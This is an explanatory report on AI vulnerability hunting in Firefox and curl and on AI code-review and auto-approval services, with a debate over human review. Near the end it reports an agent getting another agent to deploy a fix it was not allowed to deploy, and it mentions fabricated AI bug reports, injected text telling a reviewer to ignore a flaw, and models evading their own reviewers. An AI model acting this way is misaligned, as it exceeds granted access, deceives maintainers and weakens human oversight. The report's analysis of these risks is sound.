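Maintainers of live software have to judge each vulnerability report themselves, whereas in a benchmark like MalPR-Bench, researchers decide in advance which flaw a reviewer should find. Two open-source projects have described this work in unusual detail: Mozilla's web browser Firefox, and curl, a program and code library that transfers data over the internet.

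The same model can produce very different results on Firefox and curl. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that one Firefox release in April fixed 271 security bugs that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had identified. In May, Mythos found one vulnerability in curl, according to AISLE (2026), a company that sells AI security analysis.

### Firefox: 112 reports from Claude Opus 4.6

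Anthropic first had an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, reproduce known vulnerabilities in old versions of Firefox. It reproduced many, but might have learned about some in training. In February 2026 the company therefore searched the current version for unknown flaws, starting with the part that runs the JavaScript in web pages.

Within twenty minutes, Claude reported a memory flaw. One Anthropic researcher confirmed it on a separate virtual machine running the latest Firefox, and then two others did too. They sent Mozilla a description and a patch that Claude had written. By then Claude had found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser.

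Mozilla's engineers looked at a few more findings that Anthropic had checked by hand, then asked for the rest in bulk. They wanted every crash, even when Anthropic wasn't sure that it affected security. In two weeks Claude went through nearly 6,000 C++ files, and Anthropic submitted 112 reports.

Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's Red Team* counts 22 vulnerabilities found by Claude, 14 of them severe enough to be rated high, and 90 other bugs. These add up to 112, the number of reports, so apparently every report described a real bug, but only about 20% described a vulnerability. Some of the less serious bugs were failed internal checks of a kind also often found by fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of unexpected inputs. Claude also found types of logic error that years of fuzzing had missed.

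Mozilla's engineers could accept so many reports because each came with a minimal test case, a small input that triggers the bug. They could run it and see the failure without first having to understand Claude's explanation.

### From 22 vulnerabilities to 271

Mozilla then built its own harness on top of its fuzzing system. In each job, a model tries to find a bug in a particular file and write a test that demonstrates it. The harness runs the test and discards suspected bugs that it can't reproduce. Other parts of the system remove duplicates and pass the findings to engineers.

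The instruction tells the model that the bug exists, much like the prompt that probably added to the false alarms in Semgrep's 2025 audit. But here, a model that invents a bug to satisfy the request still has to make the browser fail. Mozilla had earlier tried GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet without such tests, and they raised too many false alarms for Mozilla to use them widely.

Of the 271 bugs that Mythos Preview identified for Firefox 150, 180 were high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. The high-severity share, 66%, was about the same as for Opus 4.6 (64%). Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Besides the 271, outsiders reported 41 and Mozilla found the other 111 itself, about a third with Mythos Preview, a third with other models and a third by other methods such as fuzzing.

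Mozilla attributes the rise from 22 to 271 to both better models and its better use of them, so the figures don't cleanly compare the two models. Anthropic's staff ran the first search in two weeks, while the second used a harness that Mozilla had been improving with the engineers who received the bugs. Mozilla had also found many previously unknown vulnerabilities with Opus 4.6 in its own harness before Mythos arrived. Mozilla counts the bugs it fixed but not the candidates it rejected, so precision can't be calculated from the 271.

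Mozilla rates a bug as high severity if normal behaviour, such as opening a web page, can trigger it, whether or not anyone has demonstrated an attack. Its engineers look for symptoms such as certain memory errors and assume that a determined attacker could exploit them. Firefox has several layers of defence, so an attacker usually needs more than one such bug. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 was able to exploit the Firefox bugs it had found in only two cases, with some of the browser's defences switched off.

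Newer models continue to find flaws. In November 2026, OpenAI reported 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws found with the help of GPT-6 Cyber, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026). The same month, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.2 was better at finding vulnerabilities than its predecessor, according to Kovacs's *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (2026). Mozilla had already removed hundreds of bugs from Firefox before GPT-6 Cyber searched it, so the count of 81 doesn't show that GPT-6 Cyber is worse than Mythos Preview.

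Counts of CVEs, the entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, are an even poorer guide. In Firefox 150, Mozilla grouped 316 internally found bugs under three CVEs. It now publishes a separate advisory for each memory bug it finds. *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026) warns against using CVE counts alone to measure security, since companies don't have to assign CVEs to flaws they find themselves.

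### curl: invented crashes and the end of the bounty

The curl project had a much worse start with AI reports. Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl and leads its development, explains in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) that the project was receiving three or four security reports a week in September 2025. Seven experienced maintainers handled the reports, and each one took several of them hours to days to assess. Only a small fraction described real vulnerabilities.

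Many of the others were made up by AI. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, examines one that placed the flaw in a function that didn't exist, described a crash that hadn't happened, and included output from a debugging session that nobody had run. The report looked like the evidence a careful researcher would supply, so a maintainer had to check the code to reject it.

According to Stenberg's slides, curl stopped paying for valid reports on 1 February 2026 and also left HackerOne, the website through which it received reports. AISLE says curl had paid more than $90,000 for 81 discoveries over seven years. The project returned to HackerOne in March, according to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, but still pays no rewards.

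Some researchers were already using AI well. AISLE's analyser found five flaws that curl published as CVEs, and the maintainers began using the tool on their own code. By June 2026 AISLE had found six more, including the oldest security issue anyone had reported in curl. AISLE has an interest in publicizing these successes, but curl's maintainers decided which findings deserved a CVE.

Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that October that invented reports had practically disappeared since the spring. All the hundreds of reports from the preceding months had involved AI to some extent, and they were typically accurate but far too long. Ending the bounty may have discouraged careless reporters, but it can't be the whole explanation, because *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (2026), from ISRG, the non-profit behind Let's Encrypt, describes the same improvement across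 open-source projects. Better models probably account for much of it.

### curl: more real bugs than vulnerabilities

As the invented reports disappeared, the maintainers struggled mainly with the number of accurate ones. In a May post quoted in *The pressure* (Willison, 2026), Stenberg wrote that reports were arriving at twice the 2025 rate, more than one a day. The table shows selected stages of this change.

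| Date | Reports | Maintainers' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 3 to 4 a week | A small fraction were vulnerabilities |
| Week to 11 April 2026 | 7 | 1 vulnerability |
| Early June 2026 | 22 issues from one audit | 1 vulnerability by 12 June |
| Late October 2026 | About 10 a day | 13 confirmed vulnerabilities awaiting release |
| November 2026 | 45 from Anthropic's scanner | 5 vulnerabilities |

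The April figures come from Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of 11 April 2026. About 15% to 16% of reports that spring were confirmed, according to daily.dev. An engineer from Trail of Bits did the June audit in cooperation with OpenAI, and Stenberg presumes in his *Daniel's week* of 12 June 2026 that the engineer used OpenAI's models. The October figures come from his *Daniel's week* of 24 October 2026. The 13 vulnerabilities are all those the project had confirmed but not yet announced, so dividing them by that week's reports would not give a confirmation rate.

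The latest batch, which has the clearest results, came from OSS Scanner, a free Anthropic service that searches important open-source projects for vulnerabilities. curl joined in late October, and on 5 November Anthropic sent it 45 claimed vulnerabilities, rating one medium severity and 44 low. Anthropic listed another 23 findings separately as ordinary bugs.

Stenberg (2026) gives the maintainers' initial verdicts in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. They confirmed five of the 45 reports (11.1%) as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were bugs with no security consequences, and three weren't bugs. Applying the change suggested in the remaining report would have created the flaw that report described.

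Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) identified a real problem. Stenberg considers the reports high in quality but thinks they label bugs as vulnerabilities much too often. In this batch, 80% of the reports described ordinary bugs, compared with about 43% of vulnerability reports to curl earlier in 2026.

Part of that difference arises because curl's maintainers have become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability and now dismiss more problems that are very unlikely to matter in practice. The boundary between a vulnerability and a bug was already uncertain in April. *Daniel's week* of 18 April 2026 recounts that Stenberg confirmed a seventh vulnerability for the next release and then decided it was just a bug.

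AI may be finding serious flaws in curl even though only a low share of reports is confirmed. The release of 14 October fixed 22 vulnerabilities, one of them rated high. curl had published only two others at that level since 2021, according to Stenberg's blog archive, *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*. AI probably helped find most of the 22, since every recent report had involved it.

### Confirming a report in a new run

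A reporter can filter out some mistakes before a maintainer sees them. In one method, a first run of the model searches the code and writes a vulnerability report. A new run then receives only the report and the code, and tries to confirm the flaw. In *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (2026), security researcher Thomas Ptacek describes Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini's use of this method and puts its success rate at almost 100%.

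This is fresh-context review of a report instead of a diff. The new run starts without the first run's abandoned ideas or the reasoning that led to the flaw. Its task is also narrower, because it checks a specific claim about a specific place in the code, much as PRGuard checks candidate flaws in a separate step.

The success rate is weak evidence, however, because it comes without the number of reports, who judged them, or how many real flaws the second run wrongly rejected. There is also no success rate for the same reports without the second run, so it's unclear what the second run adds.

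Someone who audited the code of Zulip, a team chat program, makes a similar recommendation in the Hacker News discussion *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's Red Team*. They found it useful to have the model carefully review each of its own findings, but this is also one user's experience, reported without numbers.

Other evidence suggests a second run won't remove nearly all false alarms if it only reads the code. The new run is given a report that a flaw exists, and Shahriar and colleagues found that such a verdict can raise false alarms. The second agent in *SBVUL* also confirmed many flaws in code that had already been repaired.

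A confirming run is more convincing if it has to produce a test that fails on the current code. Anthropic says that tools that check an agent's result in this way, which it calls task verifiers, helped Claude find the Firefox vulnerabilities. Mozilla describes the ability to create and run tests as the key feature of its harness. Neither company measured how much the tests contributed compared with the better models.

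### Why the results differed

The number of flaws found depends heavily on the project. Firefox is a very large program that runs code from any website a user visits, while curl is much smaller and mainly transfers data. A model that is equally good at searching both should find far more in Firefox. The confirmed shares are much closer than the totals of 271 and one suggest:

| Reports | Total | Vulnerabilities | Other bugs | Not bugs |
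|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 to Firefox | 112 | 22 (20%) | 90 (80%) | 0 |
| OSS Scanner to curl | 45 | 5 (11%) | 36 (80%) | 4 (9%) |

The comparison is still rough because Mozilla had asked for every crash, whereas Anthropic had already moved curl's apparent non-security bugs to a separate list. The projects also define a vulnerability differently. Mozilla assumes that a serious memory error is exploitable, while curl's maintainers ask whether the problem could plausibly harm a user. Some bugs that Mozilla would count might therefore not qualify at curl.

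Improvements in models explain the change over time better than they explain the difference between the two projects. Mozilla's early experiments with older models failed, and curl received fewer false reports as newer models came into use. But the same model, Mythos Preview, produced 271 findings in Firefox and one in curl within weeks of each other, so a difference in models can't explain that gap.

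The effort reporters put into confirming a bug also matters. Three researchers checked Anthropic's first Firefox report before Mozilla saw it. The person who sent curl the invented crash could have found that it wasn't real by trying to reproduce it. Requiring a reproducible test makes this step hard to skip, but only if someone runs the test, since the false curl report also included what looked like proof.

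Tests work especially well for memory errors, because a program can detect the failure regardless of what the software is for. A missing ownership check doesn't crash anything, so whoever writes the test has to know who is allowed to see what.

OSS Scanner's results show a similar limit even for software like curl. Each finding came with a way to reproduce it, and nearly all were real bugs, but most weren't vulnerabilities. A test can prove that a bug exists without showing whether an attacker could benefit from it. Stenberg says AI is still bad at telling which bugs are vulnerabilities, though he adds that human reporters are too.

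### Who pays for a false report

Anyone can generate a plausible report in minutes, but a maintainer may need hours to refute it. When Mozilla runs its own harness, it does both the searching and the checking, so it has a reason to filter the results. An outside reporter loses almost nothing if a report is wrong, and a bounty gives that person a reason to submit it anyway.

Accurate reports can take even more time. Stenberg says in his slides that each report takes hours to days of work, and that better reports take longer to assess. If two maintainers each spent two hours on every report, ten reports a day would take 40 hours of work, enough to occupy five people full time. A small team would have little time left to fix bugs, let alone add features.

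curl stopped accepting vulnerability reports for the month of July 2026. Stenberg said the maintainers felt immediate relief and returned to neglected features and reviews. In October they decided to handle low- and medium-severity reports in public, partly so others could help. curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* now also tells reporters to explain problems briefly in their own words instead of pasting long AI explanations.

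The 36 reports that curl downgraded to ordinary bugs were still useful, but the maintainers first had to assess them as possible vulnerabilities because they were labeled as security issues. Some reports included almost exactly the right patch, though more often people had to write the fix. Eleven of the reported bugs were still open on 18 November. Stenberg said curl might reconsider taking part if the findings remained this trivial.

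### Old code and new changes

Most of this evidence comes from searches of existing code. Mozilla's published examples include bugs that were 15 and 20 years old and had survived expert review and extensive fuzzing. They are strong evidence that current models can find serious flaws that people and older tools missed. The models' advantage was in finding so many bugs so quickly. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* quotes Mozilla as saying that an elite human researcher could have found every bug it had seen.

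These searches don't show how often a model would catch a flaw in a new change. An audit can succeed by finding ten flaws even if it misses a hundred. A reviewer of pull requests has to judge every change, including the many safe ones, and any flaw the reviewer misses enters the program. Neither project has published how many vulnerable changes a model let through or how many safe ones it held up.

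New changes could be easier to review than old code in some respects. The diff shows where to start, and a new change may contain obvious mistakes that earlier reviewers have already removed from old code. But a reviewer may have only minutes, while Mozilla's harness can work on a file for much longer and discard every failed attempt. Also, no crash would reveal the missing check on the invoice page, unlike the memory errors behind many of the Firefox findings.

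In May 2026 Mozilla planned to have its system also check patches as developers added them, and expected this to work at least as well as searching whole files. curl's maintainers already use AI bots to review proposed changes, but Stenberg's confirmation rates cover only vulnerability reports.

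## Anthropic's Code Review service: fresh-context review in daily use

Anthropic sells a service called Code Review that reviews each code change when a developer proposes it. Anthropic announced it in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* in March 2026, after using it for months on nearly all of its own pull requests. Its engineers were each producing three times as much code as a year earlier, and their colleagues often only skimmed it.

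Reviewers of this kind are now common. According to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, Copilot's reviewer alone accounts for more than one in five code reviews on GitHub.

### One pull request through the service

Suppose the online shop has turned on Code Review, and a developer opens the pull request for the invoice page. According to Anthropic's documentation, *Code Review*, several agents then read the diff and the surrounding code at the same time, each looking for a different class of problem. Together they cover logic errors, vulnerabilities, mishandled unusual cases and changes that break existing features. Anthropic doesn't say how it divides these among the agents, which AI researcher Nir Zabari complained about at the launch, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Introduces Agent-Based Code Review for Claude Code*.

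One agent might report a missing ownership check, while another reports that the page can display the wrong customer's record. A verification step then checks each report against what the code does. To do that, it would need to read the shop's database function. If the function already limits lookups to the logged-in customer, the step should discard both reports. Otherwise, the service merges them because they describe the same flaw.

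The service then ranks its findings and posts each one as a comment on the relevant line. "Important" marks a bug the developer should fix before merging, "nit" a minor issue, and "pre-existing" a bug that was there before the change. Each comment has an expandable section that explains why Claude flagged the code and how it verified the problem.

Code Review doesn't block merges. It adds an entry to the pull request's list of automatic checks, but the result is always "neutral", even when there is an important finding or the review crashes or runs out of time. A failed review doesn't restart by itself, so a developer who overlooks the error message could merge an unreviewed change. A company that wants to block merges can write its own rule using the counts of findings that the service publishes.

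A project can also give the reviewers standing instructions in a file called `REVIEW.md`. Anthropic's sample file, written for a service with many client organizations, includes an instruction to check that every database query is limited to the caller's organization. The shop could write a similar rule for customers, which would give the reviewers the requirement that the developer's request left out.

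### Reviewing the diff before anyone else sees it

Developers can also type `/code-review` in their current session. This starts a background subagent that reviews the new commits and any uncommitted changes. Its findings go back to the original session, which can then fix the code. At low and medium effort, the subagent reports only the findings it is most confident in, while higher settings cover more but may include doubtful findings.

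The documentation calls this a "forked subagent" in one place, although a fork elsewhere in Claude Code copies the whole conversation. Anthropic's general guidance says the command uses a fresh subagent, so "forked" probably means something different here.

Anthropic prefers a fresh context so that Claude won't be "biased toward code it just wrote". The self-attribution experiment supports this reason more than Song's comparison does. Anthropic also uses review within the same session. *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, by Clinton, the company's deputy head of information security, describes a plugin that has Claude review its code as it writes and fix common vulnerabilities. This early check can remove simple mistakes before a separate reviewer looks at the code.

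A reviewer told to look for gaps tends to report some even in sound code, and Anthropic warns that a developer who acts on every finding can add needless layers of code and tests for situations that can't occur. Anthropic suggests asking only for gaps that affect correctness or the stated requirements. That could be too narrow for security. If the requirements don't state who may open an invoice, for example, a reviewer following this instruction might reasonably not report a missing permission check.

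Repeated reviews make the problem worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) mentions a pull request at Anthropic that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. One rule Anthropic suggests for `REVIEW.md` is to report only important findings after the first round.

### The March 2026 figures

Anthropic published these results from its own use of the service:

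| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Pull requests with substantive review comments | 54%, up from 16% |
| Changes of more than 1,000 lines with findings | 84%, with an average of 7.5 findings |
| Changes of fewer than 50 lines with findings | 31%, with an average of 0.5 findings |
| Findings that engineers marked incorrect | Under 1% |
| Average time per review | About 20 minutes |
| Average cost per review | $15 to $25 |

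The share of changes that get "substantive" comments rose from 16% to 54%, but Anthropic doesn't define "substantive", and the figures don't measure how many of the comments identify real bugs. Clinton links the increase to a rule that agents must write a proof of each finding, which made the company more confident in the findings.

The service reports fewer findings per line in large changes. Changes of over 1,000 lines average 7.5 findings, which is fewer than 7.5 per 1,000 lines, while changes of under 50 lines average 0.5, which is more than 10 per 1,000. Large changes may contain more repetitive code with little to criticize, but the reviewers may also miss more in them, as the models tested by Yang and colleagues did.

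A review costs about the same as 9 to 15 minutes of an engineer's time, at the $100 an hour that Haynes assumed. That is cheap if it replaces a careful human review, but if an engineer still has to approve the change, the team pays for that time too. A team can also have the service review every new version of a pull request, and five versions would cost roughly $75 to $125.

### Why "marked incorrect" is not a false positive rate

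The figure of under 1% is the share of posted findings that engineers marked incorrect, which isn't necessarily the error rate. If the service posted 1,000 findings and engineers marked 8 of them incorrect, the published figure would be 0.8%. That would be impressive if the engineers had judged all 1,000. But if they had judged only 100, 8% of the judged findings would be wrong, and nobody would know how many of the other 900 were. Anthropic doesn't say how many findings engineers judged, or how they judged them.

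Even judging every report would give only the share of reports that are false. Calculating the standard false positive rate would also require knowing which changes were clean.

Engineers can also misjudge findings. In a talk about OpenAI's reviewer, Maja Trębacz describes dismissing comments on her own code and discovering, after an hour's work, that the model was right. Accepting false findings is probably common too. If a comment sounds plausible and the suggested fix is harmless, it may be quicker to accept the fix than to prove that the bug isn't real.

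Error rates were higher in tests where people checked every report. At curl, maintainers judged all 45 reports from Anthropic's scanner and found that 4 (9%) described bugs that did not exist. For nearly every model that Semgrep tested with guided prompts in mid-2026, between 9% and 32% of reports were false. Those were security audits of existing code, so Code Review may do better on ordinary bugs in new changes, but a true error rate below 1% would be surprising.

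### Nothing here measures recall

To measure recall, Anthropic would need to know which bugs the service missed, but the March figures cover only its findings. A reviewer that caught one bug in ten and described each accurately could still have under 1% of its findings marked incorrect.

Clinton says that Anthropic's current automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat website. This is the nearest thing to a recall figure, but it covers all the automated checks, not only Code Review. It could understate recall for bugs in general, because these bugs had already got past the checks in use at the time. It could also overstate recall, because the review agents have access to information about past incidents and Clinton doesn't say whether Anthropic removed it for the test.

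None of these figures is specifically about security. By default, Code Review looks for bugs that would break a live service. In Anthropic's main example, it flagged a one-line change that would have broken a service's authentication, the part that checks who a user is. The engineer said afterwards that they wouldn't have caught it. The bug was serious, but Anthropic doesn't say in the post whether it would have let the wrong people in, which would make it a vulnerability, or just locked everyone out.

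In another example, the service reviewed a change to the storage software TrueNAS and found an older bug in nearby code that kept erasing stored encryption keys. Both examples are good evidence that the service can find subtle problems, but they don't show how often it finds a missing ownership check.

### OpenAI's reviewer and the comments that authors act on

OpenAI published a fuller account of the reviewer built into its coding agent, Codex. In it, Trębacz and colleagues put precision ahead of recall because developers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. For the automatic checks they use when training models to write code, they accept more false alarms in order to catch more mistakes, because no developer has to read those results.

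Anthropic advertises depth instead, but its verification step makes a similar trade-off, because any filter strict enough to remove most false alarms will probably also discard some real bugs. Neither company has published how many real bugs its filtering discards.

Trębacz and colleagues report that developers change their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This is more informative than Anthropic's figure, because a code change shows that someone took the comment seriously. It still doesn't measure precision, since developers may make a harmless change to satisfy the reviewer or postpone fixing a real bug.

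The two companies' figures are compatible. Nearly half of OpenAI's comments led to no change, but some of those were probably correct but too minor to bother with, and developers may have ignored others without checking them. Developers at Anthropic wouldn't mark either kind as wrong.

The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex had written by itself in OpenAI's cloud service. Authors acted on 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written changes. The reviewer may raise more false alarms on Codex's code, or people may take less care with code they didn't write.

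OpenAI also tested the reviewer's recall on bugs that people had already identified in OpenAI's own code. The reviewer found a larger share of the bugs in human-written code than in Codex's code, and its recall on Codex's code fell more sharply when it had less time to think. This fits the evidence that models share blind spots with their own reviewers, although the bugs in Codex's code may have been harder to find. The test excludes bugs that nobody had noticed, so it doesn't measure recall for all bugs.

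OpenAI also worries that, because the same model writes and reviews Codex's code, it might learn to write code that its own reviewer doesn't flag. Trębacz and colleagues say there is no clean way to measure this directly, so they watch how often the reviewer finds useful problems in each kind of code. They also report that fewer merged changes now need later bug fixes, but give no numbers. Their results are a year old, and current models may behave differently.

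### From comments to approvals

In March, Anthropic said that Code Review wouldn't approve pull requests because that was still a human decision. Likewise, in Anthropic's *ai in the pr review loop*, part of a training course, a person responsible for the code approves each change.

Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, describes the more extensive process that the team was using by October. A second agent reviews each diff in a fresh context before the pull request is opened. Code Review and a separate security review follow, and an unresolved finding from either one blocks the merge. A classifier model then sorts changes by risk to determine whether each needs approval from two people, one person or nobody. Changes to some parts of the code always need a person's approval.

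From June to September, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that the team later reverted (undid) fell by more than 40%. This is encouraging, but if merges had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the number of reverted changes would still have risen by a fifth. The team can also switch off a faulty feature without reverting the change, so the share of reverts doesn't capture every mistake. It is an even weaker measure of security, because a flaw such as a page that shows customers each other's invoices can go unnoticed for months.

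On 23 November, Anthropic offered customers a similar process (*Introducing Claude Ship*, 2026). One new agent fixes problems that reviewers raise, and another, Claude Approvals, can approve changes that a team's written policy allows. Code Review now has quick, standard and deep settings. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* that Anthropic advises most customers to start by only observing what Claude Approvals would decide.

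Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* suggests two approvers for changes to billing code and one for test data that has passed Code Review. But the author of a change can count as one of them. If the shop's policy required one approver, the developer who requested the invoice page could be the only human to approve it. A rule that lets Claude approve a change doesn't itself start a review, so Claude can approve code that nothing has reviewed unless the policy requires Code Review to pass first.

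### The argument for ending human review

In June 2026, between Anthropic's two announcements, Monperrus argued that companies should stop requiring human review for most changes. People review code to find defects, enforce conventions, spread knowledge and keep colleagues aware of changes. Monperrus claims that agents can now do all of this at lower cost. Developers at large companies spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review, and a change often waits more than a day for comments. According to research at Microsoft, human reviewers mostly catch superficial problems.

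Monperrus also argues that the common practice of requiring a person to approve an agent's code is a dead end. An agent can produce hundreds of plausible lines that pass their tests, and a person without time to study them will approve them anyway. As agents write more code, the review queue grows and each review gets more superficial.

Wang reports that changes to Anthropic's main codebase rose from about 2,500 a day in May to more than 30,000 in September. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take 2,500 hours a day, the full working time of more than 300 people. Anthropic similarly says that after the tenth permission request in Claude Code, a user is just clicking through.

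This is a strong argument against relying on hurried human approval, but it doesn't show that agents are good enough to replace it. Monperrus reports no new experiment, and much of the evidence comes from SWE-bench, which tests whether agents can write patches that pass a project's tests. SusVibes showed that such code is often insecure. Monperrus also calls agent reviews instantaneous and deterministic, but Anthropic's take 20 minutes on average, and PRGuard reversed up to a quarter of its verdicts when Chen and colleagues ran it again.

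The most useful evidence would be a count of the serious flaws that people catch after an agent has approved a change. If that number were close to zero, mandatory human review would be hard to justify. Monperrus argues that the number is shrinking but doesn't measure it.

### The case for keeping a human decision

A person may know requirements that a reviewing agent can't find in the code. For example, someone at the shop knows whether customers should see only their own invoices, while an agent may have to guess. Monperrus accepts this and would keep human oversight for changes that depend on such requirements, for major design decisions, and for security-critical code in regulated systems.

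Agents can also be manipulated in a way that people can't. Whoever submits a change can include text telling the reviewing model to overlook a flaw. Monperrus acknowledges that nobody has a complete defence against this. Adding more agents helps only if the same text doesn't mislead them all.

Clinton argues that Anthropic's review agents don't share biases and blind spots because each has a narrow task. This is doubtful if they all run on the same model, since Nogueira and colleagues found that changing a model's prompt did little to make its failures more independent. Separate reviews by the same model do catch mistakes, so one user quoted by InfoQ went too far in saying that having Claude review Claude's code didn't meet even a minimum safety standard. But the objection is fair if such a review is the only check.

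Human review can catch behavior that a company didn't anticipate. Anthropic had an agent that investigated failures and could write a fix but couldn't deploy it. After a model upgrade, the agent asked another Claude agent to push the fix, without being told to do so. According to Clinton, a human review step caught this. An automatic rule might have caught it too, but Anthropic had no such rule because it hadn't expected the agents to cooperate in this way.

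Human review also helps a team understand its own software, which Wang describes as one of its two purposes. InfoQ reports Anthropic's claim that nobody keeps a complete mental model of Claude Code. The same was probably true of many large programs before AI. But if people read less of the code, they will be less able to judge the difficult changes that still reach them. Monperrus suggests having agents write explanations and relying more on pair programming and mentoring, which might help if people make time for them.

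In practice, the two positions are closer than the title *The End of Code Review* suggests. Monperrus wants people to decide on high-risk changes, and Anthropic already reserves some code for human review. Recognizing high-risk changes is the harder problem. The one-line change that would have broken authentication looked routine, and so would thirty lines that display an invoice. Letting such changes through without human review is itself a security judgement, and a classifier used for this can miss flaws just as a reviewer can.

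Rules based on file location can help, for example by requiring human review of any change that touches customer records. Anthropic also has people check a sample of its automatic approvals, sampling risky ones more heavily, and tests its reviewers by trying to slip malicious changes past them. Those checks could provide the missing recall figures. For instance, if people carefully examined 500 randomly chosen automatic approvals and found serious flaws in 5, they could estimate that about 1% of such approvals were mistaken. Clinton describes both checks but gives no results from either.
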